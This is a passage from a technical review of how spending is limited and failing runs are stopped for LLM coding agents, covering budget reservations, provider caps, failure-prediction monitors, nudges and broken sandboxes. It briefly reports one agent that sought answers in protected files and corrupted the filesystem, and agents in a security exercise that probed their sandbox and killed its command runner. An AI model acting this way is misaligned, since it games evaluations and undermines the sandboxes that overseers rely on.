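3. Make the call.
4. Replace the reserved amount with the actual cost and return the difference to the budget.

Suppose each call could cost at most $0.90. If $9.80 has already been spent, the monitor blocks all five agents. If $8.00 has been spent, two agents get reservations, which brings the committed total to $9.80, and the monitor blocks the other three. If those two calls then cost $0.60 each, the actual total is $9.20.

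The second step has to both check and reserve. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under strict permissions, distinguishes a reservation, which sets aside part of the budget for a call, from a quick check, which can reject a call that is too expensive but sets nothing aside. When a call fails, the software releases the reservation if it can confirm that the call never started. If it can't tell what happened and has no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. It counts each charge against the agent that made the call and every process above it, so an agent can't escape its budget by starting sub-agents.

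### Khan's budget experiments

Besides cataloguing overruns, Khan built a mechanism that reserves budget before each call. He compared it with five set-ups of existing tools on a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Three of the set-ups capped the number of steps, and two counted cost after each call. All five went over budget in 30 of 30 trials, while Khan's mechanism never did.

He then tested the race by having three agents make one call each at the same time from a shared budget. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. A call normally cost 23, and the monitor reserved 31 for it.

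| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Amount spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no protection | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each agent, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate share for each agent, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

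The three protected designs never went over budget, but with a budget of 60, the design with separate shares refused every call because each agent's share of 20 was less than the reservation. The Python version allowed one call, although two would have cost only 46. The last design spent so little because Khan tested it with a much shorter prompt. A count of overshoots therefore means little without the number of calls allowed.

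Khan set the model to behave almost identically each time, so the 30 trials are close to one trial repeated. They show that the race happens under these conditions, but not how often it happens in real use. In a separate test of 160 runs with varied model outputs, his mechanism never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call.

The advantage of the Rust version with separate shares is that Rust's compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after dividing it, so a programmer can't create the unprotected version by accident. Khan found that this made no difference for a single agent, where a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did just as well.

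Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. A method that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first made the reservation nearly exact but added about one to two seconds to each call, or up to three minutes over a run of 100 turns.

The reserved money goes back to the budget after the call, but until then other agents can't use it. When a budget is nearly spent, a large reservation also blocks calls that the remaining money would have covered. In a test with a budget of five cents, Khan's mechanism allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with about a fifth of the money unspent.

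Reserving money before a call prevents overspending only if the reservation covers the most the call could cost. The monitor normally calculates this maximum from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply. But reasoning models also produce text that the user never sees, and the provider bills for it. According to Khan, this hidden text can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible reply, and the limit on reply length does not cap it. A monitor can reserve far more to allow for this, but then it refuses more calls that would have fit within the budget. Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control and the reservation as a second layer.

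The mechanism also depends on accurate reports of usage. In a simulation, Khan had the provider report only half of the true cost. Two-thirds of sessions went over budget, and the average overrun across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the total against the real bill after every three calls cut that average overrun to 23%. Outside the simulation, Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures in one popular framework. Cancelling a reply partway through can also leave the monitor without the final count.

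### Steering before halting in TokenOps

Microsoft's TokenOps applies a budget to a whole run, even when several agents in separate programs work on it. Each model call carries the run's identifier, and a wrapper around the model client checks the run's spending before sending the call. Microsoft uses fixed rules for these checks instead of a language model so that the system being controlled doesn't decide whether to stop itself.

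In an early version, a research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them, and the two were meant to share a budget of $2. Each agent kept its own count of spending, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 and still pass every check. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into a shared ledger.

Teams can choose how strictly the wrapper checks the ledger. By default, it reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after each call. This is fast, but several agents can act on the same outdated total, which brings back the race condition. The strict option reads the ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip. Coding agents' model calls often take seconds, so the delay should hardly matter. A strict read still needs a reservation, since two agents can read the same correct total at the same moment. If the wrapper refuses calls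 whenever it can't reach the ledger, a ledger fault will stop every agent.

TokenOps has ten rules and tries to steer a run before halting it. Microsoft tested this by giving the research agent garbled search results, so it kept searching for information it could never find. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from what it had. It then lowered the maximum reply length so that the worst-case cost would fit in the remaining budget. When the run reached its budget, TokenOps halted it and recorded which rule had triggered the halt.

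Steering a long coding run to a cheaper model has a cost of its own. The cheaper model has no cached copy of the history, so the first call after the switch is billed at the full input price for all of it. Trimming the prompt, another steering action, has the same drawback.

Across 27 trials, average spending per run fell from $0.068 without TokenOps to $0.014 with it, and the share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%. The second comparison is less impressive because a run without controls counted as a failure if it finished its task but cost too much. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps cannot check this. Microsoft also has not yet measured how often the rules halt a run that should have continued.

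### Spending limits from model and cloud providers

No bug in a team's own code can bypass a limit set at the provider, but the team has to check that the limit actually blocks requests. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly project cap from OpenAI because, according to the settings page, OpenAI would reject requests above it. Later, a customer set a project budget of $1 and found that it triggered a warning email but did not stop calls. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, the customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits were no longer hard limits.

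OpenAI now offers both spending alerts and hard limits. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that calls continue after an alert, while a hard limit makes them fail with error 429. This error usually means a program is sending requests too fast, so many programs respond by waiting and trying again. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* warns that retrying won't help after a hard limit is reached. A harness has to read the more detailed error code, or it may keep retrying all night when the call can't succeed.

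Amazon's and Google's cloud services both introduced spending limits in 2026. Google announced its limits in April, in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026), and a public preview followed in July. AWS announced its own in September. The details come from AWS's guides and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | A whole project | One service in one project |
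| At the limit | AWS stops everything in the project | Google blocks new requests, and those in progress finish |
| Data | AWS deletes it if the customer does nothing for 90 days | Google deletes nothing |
| Smallest limit | $20, or more if AWS expects higher spending | None stated |
| Availability | A limited number of customers | Public preview |

Google's cap takes effect within minutes for AI services, according to Nambi, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. If 200 agents each spend $3 an hour, a delay of five minutes adds $50. If the customer lifts the cap to let work continue, it won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount.

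AWS offers optional controls that act a few days before a project would reach its limit. When AWS "pauses" one of the most expensive virtual servers, it saves copies of the disks and then terminates the server, which would end any agent run in progress. When it "pauses" some custom AI models, it deletes the trained model, and the customer has to train it again.

Both companies' limits are also too coarse to single out one bad run. If a looping agent uses up the project's budget, the other agents stop too. A team therefore needs smaller limits inside the large one. A companion guide from AWS recommends separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, enforced outside the agent's own loop.

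### The argument for hard caps by default

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services which charge by use should come with a cap already switched on. His argument has four premises:

1. Coding agents make it much easier to start software that costs money, such as programs that call paid services.
2. Such software can keep spending while its owner is asleep, and a warning email won't stop it.
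3. Most businesses and individuals would rather have their software return errors than receive a surprise bill of more than $10,000.
4. Some people don't foresee the danger, so they would not think to switch on a cap.

He concludes that the cap should be the default, and that anyone who wants to go without one should have to tick a clearly worded box.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the 63 overruns in Khan's catalogue are consistent with them. The fourth rests on stories Willison has heard, but it is plausible. The third is a guess about what people prefer, and the main objection is to this premise, because a cap can stop valuable work. A business may lose more from an hour of errors in its online shop than from a large bill.

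Willison replies that such a business can remove the cap. That works for a company that knows its risks, but one that doesn't foresee the danger of a bill may also miss the danger of a cap. The objection is weaker for unattended coding agents, because halting one usually delays work without interrupting service to customers. But if the agents share a project with the online shop, their spending can reach the cap and shut down the shop, so a team that uses project-wide caps should give its agents a separate project.

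Caps interrupt useful work, sometimes when it is nearly finished. Zhang and colleagues gave 24 workflows a fixed budget of $0.10 each. Thirteen finished, and the cap interrupted nine others that had each completed nine of their ten milestones. Under another scheme, the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 if a separate program verified that the agent was making progress, and 22 of the 24 finished. The researchers note that the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a cap should stop the work in a way that lets the agent resume, so that a person can review it and decide whether to pay a few cents more.

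An attacker can also exploit a cap by launching a denial-of-wallet attack to use up the budget and stop the work. This is usually better for the victim than an unlimited loss, but a cap still needs other defences that act before it, such as the growth rule.

Finally, no single default cap suits both a hobby project and a company with 200 agents. AWS partly solves this by basing the lowest limit a customer can set on its recent spending, so normal use is unlikely to hit the limit. But high spending in one month raises the minimum for the next, so a team that turns to spending limits because a runaway agent has just cost it $5,000 may be unable to set one much below that amount.

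## Predicting failure and stopping a run early

*Early stopping* means ending a run because a monitor predicts that it will fail, even if most of the budget is left. A spending cap is based on what a run has cost so far, so it lets a hopeless run continue up to the limit and may halt an expensive run one step before it succeeds. Early stopping could avoid both mistakes, but each prediction costs money and some will be wrong.

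### Cost per retained solve

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluates early stopping by its *cost per retained solve*, which is the total cost of running and monitoring the agents divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor did not stop.

Suppose a team starts 100 runs at $1 each, and 70 of them would succeed. The monitor costs $1 in total and stops 15 of the 30 failing runs halfway through. The result depends on how many runs that would have succeeded it also stops halfway through by mistake.

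| | No monitor | Stops 2% of successes | Stops 10% of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on failing runs | – | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Saved on successful runs | – | $0.70 | $3.50 |
| Total cost, with monitor | $100.00 | $92.80 | $90.00 |
| Tasks solved (average) | 70 | 68.6 | 63 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.43 | $1.35 | $1.43 |

At 2%, the cost per solved task falls by about 5%. At 10%, the cost does not fall, although the monitor still catches half of the failures.

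The general rule uses three shares. Let *g* be the share of the agents' cost that stopping avoids, *m* the monitor's cost as a share of the agents' original cost, and *r* the share of successes that the monitor stops. Then

new cost per solve ÷ old cost per solve = (1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*),

which is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*. In the last column of the table, *g* is 0.11, *m* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.10, so the two sides are equal.

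The measure leaves out the value of a solved task. In the 2% column, the team saves $7.20 and loses 1.4 solved tasks, or about $5 per lost task. If a developer has to do that task by hand, it will cost far more than $5. A team with valuable tasks should therefore accept losing fewer solved tasks than the break-even rule allows.

### How StopLoss works

StopLoss is a small monitor that learns to predict failure from finished runs. Liang and colleagues built it in six steps:

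1. They collected agents' runs on 4,867 repair tasks, with the final test verdict for each run.
2. They cut short windows out of each run. A window contains the step count and the three most recent actions with their results.
3. They labelled each window by the outcome of its run. Every window from a failed run got the label "abort". Windows from a successful run got "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps.
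4. They trained five copies of a small language model to predict the label.
5. They scored 90 successful runs, noted the highest "abort" score in each, and set a threshold that at most 5% of those runs would have reached.
6. In use, the monitor checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. It ends the run the first time the five models' average score reaches the threshold.

The labels are rough because every step in a failed run counts as "abort", even if many of them were sensible. The models learn which steps are more common in runs that end badly. They output a score without writing any text, so a check costs about $0.00024.

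The researchers then replayed 1,276 recorded runs to see which ones the monitor would have stopped. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified and the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Change in cost per solve | Successes stopped | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 |
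| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 |
| Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 |

In the third row, the monitor stopped more good runs than bad ones. The cost per solve still fell, because total spending dropped by about 45% while the number of solved tasks dropped by 28%. Few teams would want to lose that many solved tasks for those savings.

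The threshold was meant to stop about 5% of successful runs, but it stopped 28% on these tasks. One likely reason is that successful runs were longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13. Longer runs go through more checks, and a single high score is enough to end a run.

The 4.5% saving in the first row is fragile. In a slightly larger set of the same runs, the monitor correctly stopped eight failures, and three of them accounted for two-thirds of the cost avoided. Liang and colleagues also charged cached input at full price, which overstates the cost of the runs and understates the relative cost of monitoring. The saving would disappear if monitoring cost 3.8 times as much, and a cache discount that cut the cost of the runs to about a quarter would have much the same effect. The savings on SWE-bench Pro would remain even if monitoring cost ten times as much.

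Three cases suggest what the monitor responds to. It correctly stopped one run at step 17, which saved $0.23 of the run's $0.31 cost. It missed a failing run in which the agent's own tests passed and the agent was ready to finish. It also stopped a run that would have succeeded, while the agent was struggling with an unresponsive terminal. The sandbox can cause such trouble, rather than the agent's choices, and stopping the agent then doesn't fix the fault.

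### The judge that ranked best and lost money

Liang and colleagues gave the same windows to six LLM judges. On the Verified runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUC in the study, at 0.747, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. It stopped 32% of the failures and 4.3% of the successes, which saved 16% of the agents' cost. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, so the cost per solved task rose by about 35%, based on the formula (1 − 0.16 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35.

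Another judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent $33.20 on checking runs that had cost $28.44 in total.

Judges do better when the runs are expensive. On SWE-bench Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge lowered the cost per solve by 26.5%, compared with 30.6% for StopLoss. The judge also kept 102 of the 107 successes and caught 33 failures, while StopLoss kept 98 and caught 21. A team that cares about solved tasks might well prefer the judge there. Calling a judge only after a cheap rule flags a run, as LivePlan does with its adviser, might keep some of that accuracy at a lower price.

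### Runs that have already succeeded

Successful runs waste money too. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in solved runs came after the agent had first produced a correct patch. The agents spent most of those steps verifying and exploring, and their later edits sometimes broke the fix.

In ordinary work, a monitor can use the project's own tests to decide when to stop a run, but it doesn't have the hidden tests that determine whether a patch is correct on a benchmark. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined a rule that stops the agent once the project's tests have passed twice. The rule lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points in the harness SWE-agent, but by only 0.3 points in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Changes made after the stopping point were about equally useful in both, but SWE-agent made them in 40% of runs and mini-SWE-agent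 in 10%. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping raised the share solved by 0.9 points, because the model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired. A team would have to measure the effect on its own agents before using such a rule.

### Restarting a stopped run

Stopping a run saves money but leaves the task unsolved. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a failure monitor with a second attempt by the same model.

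Their monitor, FailFast, is even smaller than StopLoss. It reads the task description and the last eight steps. The researchers trained it on final outcomes and on partial progress, which they measured by replaying the agents' commands and checking how many of the failing tests each intermediate patch had fixed. The monitor stops a run only after several alarms, and never before step 20.

With a threshold meant to stop 5% of runs that would have succeeded, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens for agents on four models. The largest saving, 20.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, works out at about 16% fewer tokens per solved task. A rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4% for the same model, more than half as much, because failing runs tend to be long.

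For restarts, the researchers let the monitor stop more runs, up to a target of 25% of those that would have succeeded. They compared a *cold restart*, which begins from nothing, with their own method, RestartSmart. RestartSmart also begins with an empty history, but it gives the agent a command that can show, apply or remove the edits from the stopped run. The edits are not applied at first, and the prompt includes a warning that they may be wrong. RestartSmart takes the first run's edits only after that run has made a change and then gone five steps without another, to avoid passing on a half-finished edit.

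| Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 66.6% | 100% |
| Cold restart | 66.8% | 118% |
| Restart with the old edits | 71.8% | 144% |

For every 100 tasks, RestartSmart uses the equivalent of 44 more runs to solve about five more tasks, or more than eight runs for each extra solved task. Without the monitor, a solved task takes 1.5 runs on average. RestartSmart can still be worthwhile if a solved task is worth much more than the computing, but it doesn't save money.

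### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A run can fail because the task is too hard for the agent or because this attempt went wrong. A restart makes sense only in the second case, but an ordinary AUC doesn't show which kind of failure a monitor detects.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks four times each, and a monitor gives all four attempts at a task the same risk score.

| | Risk score | Attempts that fail | Attempts that succeed |
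|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard task | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |

The *pooled AUC* compares every failing attempt with every successful one across both tasks, which gives 16 pairs. The failing attempt has the higher score in nine pairs, the same score in six and the lower score in one. A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUC is (9 + 3)/16, or 0.75.

The *within-task AUC* compares only attempts at the same task. Each of the two tasks has three such pairs, and all six are ties, so the within-task AUC is 0.5. The monitor doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, even though it looks useful on the first measure.

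*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Most attempts at a given task ended the same way. A predictor given only how often an agent solved each task, and nothing about the current attempt, reached a pooled AUC of 0.97 but a within-task AUC of 0.50.

They then tested monitors that read the first 20,000 tokens of a run. The within-task AUC was about 0.50, which is chance level, for every method, including a small language model adapted from FailFast and tested on 32,406 attempts. On the main dataset, a simpler model based on counts of the agent's actions reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, by which point only 23% of the runs were still going. At 20,000 tokens, only a third of the agents had edited any code, so many attempts may not yet have gone right or wrong.

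*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines the same question across several benchmarks and kinds of monitor. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, it also found that high pooled scores mostly reflect task difficulty.

### Continuing or starting again

Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated cold restarts. When a rule stopped a run at 20,000 tokens, another recorded attempt at the same task took its place, and both had to fit within one token limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, the second attempt had 55,000 left and had to explore the code again.

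In one setting, agents that continued without a restart solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens. When the monitor restarted runs with below-median scores, the agents solved 20.7% and used 69,900 tokens. Continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of agent, limit and restart rule.

That count makes restarting look worse than it should. In half of the combinations, the limit was 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left at most 30,000 for the second attempt. At least 91% of runs needed more than that. But continuing also did better than restarting in 111 of the 112 combinations with higher limits.

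Choosing which runs to restart by their scores beat choosing them at random in two of the four settings, by up to 2 percentage points. Nearly all of this advantage came from choosing between tasks. The monitor stopped more runs on hard tasks, where runs were less likely to succeed anyway.

### Which findings conflict

The restart results don't contradict the savings from StopLoss, because StopLoss ends a run without starting another. If the agent can't solve a task, stopping saves money however good the attempt was. But Liang and colleagues used one run per task for each agent, so their results can't show whether the monitor detected bad attempts or just hard tasks.

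In the main dataset used by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first 20,000 tokens of a run contained some information about difficulty that the task description lacked. A prediction from the description alone had a pooled AUC of 0.57, and adding those tokens raised it to 0.61, though this improvement may not be worth 20,000 tokens. The paper therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that a monitor which only recognises hard tasks is wasteful because a team could screen out those tasks before running them.

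*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* appears to disagree with *Continue or Restart?* about restarts, but its gains come from keeping the old edits, which the other study did not test. The two studies have similar results for cold restarts, which discard those edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, the figures for Qwen3.6-27B imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded if they had continued. After cold restarts, 81 succeeded. This would be expected if the monitor could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B and a stricter threshold, successes among the 167 stopped runs rose from 24 to 37, so the monitor may have identified some bad attempts. The second attempts also got a fresh budget, which may explain part of the rise.

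How well a run's early behaviour predicts failure is still disputed. When Wang and colleagues hid the recent steps from FailFast, the share of failures it caught fell from 58% to 45% at one setting, so the monitor does use the agent's behaviour. The version that Srinivasan and colleagues tested made only one check, at 20,000 tokens, and was not trained on partial progress. They also tested it on code projects that were not in its training data, while Wang and colleagues ensured only that the test tasks were new. A within-task AUC for the original FailFast would show how much of its saving comes from detecting bad attempts.

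### Lack of progress

Some failing runs stop making progress, which is a more specific sign of failure than a high risk score. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress against milestones. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans for the task, and the system keeps the milestones that most of the plans share. One of its rules stops a run after 16 observations without progress towards the next milestone.

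In replays of SWE-bench Pro runs, this rule accounted for two-thirds of the stopped runs. It contributed 4.86 of the 8.40 percentage points of steps saved, and rules about dangerous actions and poor work contributed the rest. This rule could catch an agent whose useless edits each produce a new error, which the no-progress rule would miss because it looks for repeated results.

The evidence is limited because the replays covered only 39 tasks. The 8.4% counts the steps avoided in every stopped run, whether or not the run would have succeeded, so it can't be converted into a cost per solve.

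### Nudging a looping agent

A monitor that finds an agent in a loop can steer it with a message, or *nudge*, instead of stopping the run. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 cases in which an agent had repeatedly got stuck or skipped parts of the expected workflow. When the monitor detected a loop, it removed the latest step from the agent's history and told the agent to summarise the problem and choose one decisive next step.

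| Agent's model | Cases | Solved without nudges | Solved with nudges | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41 → 28 |
| Devstral | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 100 → 40 |

The comparison somewhat favours the nudges, because a case without nudges counted as solved only if all the problematic repeat runs solved it, while a case with nudges needed only one successful run. The experiment also had no group in which the monitor killed the looping agents. But a killed run can't solve its task, so even at the lowest solve rate with nudges, 17.8%, nudging is better than killing if a solved task is worth the extra steps.

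Nudging can do harm when the monitor applies it widely. Wang and colleagues tried the same method in preliminary tests, and the overall share of solved tasks fell slightly, probably because the messages disrupted runs that were going well.

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when intervening pays. Let *f* be the share of runs that would fail, *v* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it disrupts. The intervention gains *f* · *v* and loses (1 − *f*) · *d*, so it helps only if

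*f* > *d*/(*v* + *d*).

In that study's question-answering test, agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without intervention. Intervening did not help and often did harm, even when the monitor predicted failure accurately.

Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, a system in which a stronger model advises a coding agent during the run. With Qwen3.5-9B, the advice rescued 24% of failing runs and disrupted 17% of successful ones. At those rates, advice helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 42% of the time. The agent failed 52% of the time, and the advice raised its success rate by 4.2 percentage points. With Qwen3.6-27B, the advice rescued 14% and disrupted 12%, which raises the threshold to 46%. That agent failed only 33% of the time, and the advice lowered its success rate by 3.2 points. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the pattern explains why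 it is safer to give advice only in runs that are clearly stuck. Nearly all of those would fail anyway, so there are few successes to disrupt.

Evidence from actual use is weaker but consistent with this. In *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, a nudge ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) built a harness that reminds a stalled agent to change its approach, and the agent solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. But the harness also shortened old tool results to free space in a very small context window, which may account for most of the gain.

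Repeated nudges seem to work less well. In Nanda and colleagues' study of Wink, an LLM judge found that agents recovered from loops and similar reasoning problems in 94% of runs with a single nudge, but only 74% of runs with several. The runs that needed several were probably harder to begin with.

After three identical calls, the harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns the agent and skips the repeated call. If the agent makes the same call again, the harness pauses the run and asks the user whether to continue. If nobody is watching overnight, the run would stay paused until morning, which delays the task but prevents further paid calls.

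## Telling a broken environment from a failing agent

Nudging or restarting an agent does little good when its sandbox is broken. If the compiler can't write to the disk, a better plan won't help, and a second attempt on the same machine will probably fail too. So a monitor that detects a failing run needs to identify the source of the failure before it acts.

An *environment fault* is a failure caused by the sandbox, its services or the task set-up rather than by the agent's choices. The table classifies these faults. An *image* is the template a platform uses to create sandboxes.

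| Kind | Examples | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The host kills the container, the disk fills up, the network drops | Unrelated commands start failing at the same time |
| Set-up | A package is missing or has the wrong version | The same command fails in every sandbox from that image |
| Task | The tests reject work that follows the instructions | Different reasonable solutions fail the same test |
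| Damage by an agent | An agent moves a system library or fills the disk | The sandbox worked until the agent ran a certain command |

An agent that damages its machine fails because of its own choice, so the damage fits the definition of a broken environment only for other agents' runs on that machine. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and error, makes the same distinction. It counts a run as a failure if the run exhausts its own memory allowance, but leaves the run out of the results if the server kills it because another run took the memory.

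### Agents that crash shared machines

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek runs sandboxes for training and testing its models. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and serves about three million sandboxes a day. Each machine can host 3,200 containers. These containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that crashes the kernel can also end other runs on the same machine.

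Some of the crashes came from ordinary commands. One agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text. The search reached `/proc`, where Linux exposes the kernel's internal data, and reading one of the files there triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent, working on a security exercise, should have sent its attack commands to a separate virtual machine. It ran them in its own container instead and crashed the kernel that container ran on. A third agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever. The platform was recording all output so that users could fetch it later, and the recording grew to tens of gigabytes.

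Huang and colleagues don't report how often such things happen. They also describe a less innocent case, in which an agent looking for answers in protected files tried to swap the contents of two files. This corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down.

### Memory limits, time limits and missing packages

A failure is harder to classify when the agent's own build exceeds a memory limit. One useful test is whether a known correct solution would have run in the same sandbox with room to spare. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test in *Benchmarks as Software* when they repaired faulty benchmark tasks, raising any limit that was too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. If a correct solution needs 4 GB of memory, a 4 GB limit is a fault because a brief spike can kill the run, but a 6 GB limit is acceptable.

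A task called bn-fit-modify shows how the test works. It requires some statistical modelling and comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve through a command line. Some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. A leaner solution needs no extra packages, so if that solution fits within the limit, the agent is at fault. That may seem harsh if nobody told the agent about the limit. A team that only wants the work done would add memory even if the agent was at fault, because that is the easiest fix.

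Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from February 2026. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that as many as 6% of Terminal-Bench tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Their cluster guaranteed each task its recommended resources but killed any container that exceeded them. They ran the benchmark with the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from this strict one (1×) to no limit.

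| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Between 1× and 3×, infrastructure errors fell by almost two-thirds, but the success rate hardly changed. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. A crash in the trace therefore doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without it.

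Above 3×, success rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources must also have helped runs that had not been crashing. They let agents install large packages and run heavy test suites. At that level, a memory limit is part of the task's difficulty. The effect depends on the type of work. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times.

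A short time limit can also make a capable agent look like a failing one. In tests of a repaired version of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than another harness, Terminus-2, but the gap closed when they extended the limit. Terminus-2 had mostly been slower, rather than worse at solving the tasks. A later version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely run out of time.

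When a package is missing, the agent is at fault only if it could have installed it. If the sandbox can reach a package site and the agent never tries, the failure is the agent's. If the sandbox has no network and the image lacks something the task needs, the set-up is at fault. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an image lacked a security program called SoftHSM, so the test that needed it could not run. The grader, the program that runs the tests and decides the result, counted the skipped test as a failure.

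An agent can also misinterpret a real problem in its environment. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to create a shared directory with `sudo`, a command that gives administrator rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", meaning the program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the directory in the wrong place. The researchers attributed this failure to the agent's false assumption, even though `sudo` was missing.

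### Signals of a broken environment

Every command returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and 0 means success. Some faults also leave a recognisable pattern, or *crash signature*. On Linux, exit code 137 usually means that something forcibly killed the process, as the system does when memory runs out, and a full disk produces the message "No space left on device". A monitor can search for these patterns with very little computation.

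Exit codes can be misleading, because a command may report success without running the intended tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that builds training sandboxes and reads the test program's detailed results instead of relying on exit codes. It accepts a sandbox only if the test program finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gives the same results on repeated runs.

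A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that a sandbox is still alive. DeepSeek's platform similarly keeps a communication channel open to each sandbox and marks the sandbox as failed if the channel closes. This detects a dead container but not a full disk, because a sandbox with a full disk still responds. The agent can also cause the signal to be lost. In a security exercise described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents probed the machinery of their own sandbox in 23 of 146 sessions. Across the environments where the researchers saw such probing, agents' actions included killing the program that runs their commands.

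A *health probe* is a check with a known correct result. For a benchmark task, the best probe is to run the reference solution, which should pass. Dan and colleagues also submit an empty patch, which should fail, because a grader that passes everything would pass the reference solution too. Everyday work has no reference solution, but a team can check that the original code builds, that tests that passed yesterday still pass, and that the sandbox can write a small file.

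Comparing agents on the same image gives another clue. If 40 agents get the same error from the same command, the image is a likely cause, but shared failure is weak evidence without a probe. *ProbeAgent* (2026) checked nine environments in which every tested agent had failed, and the reference solution worked in all nine.

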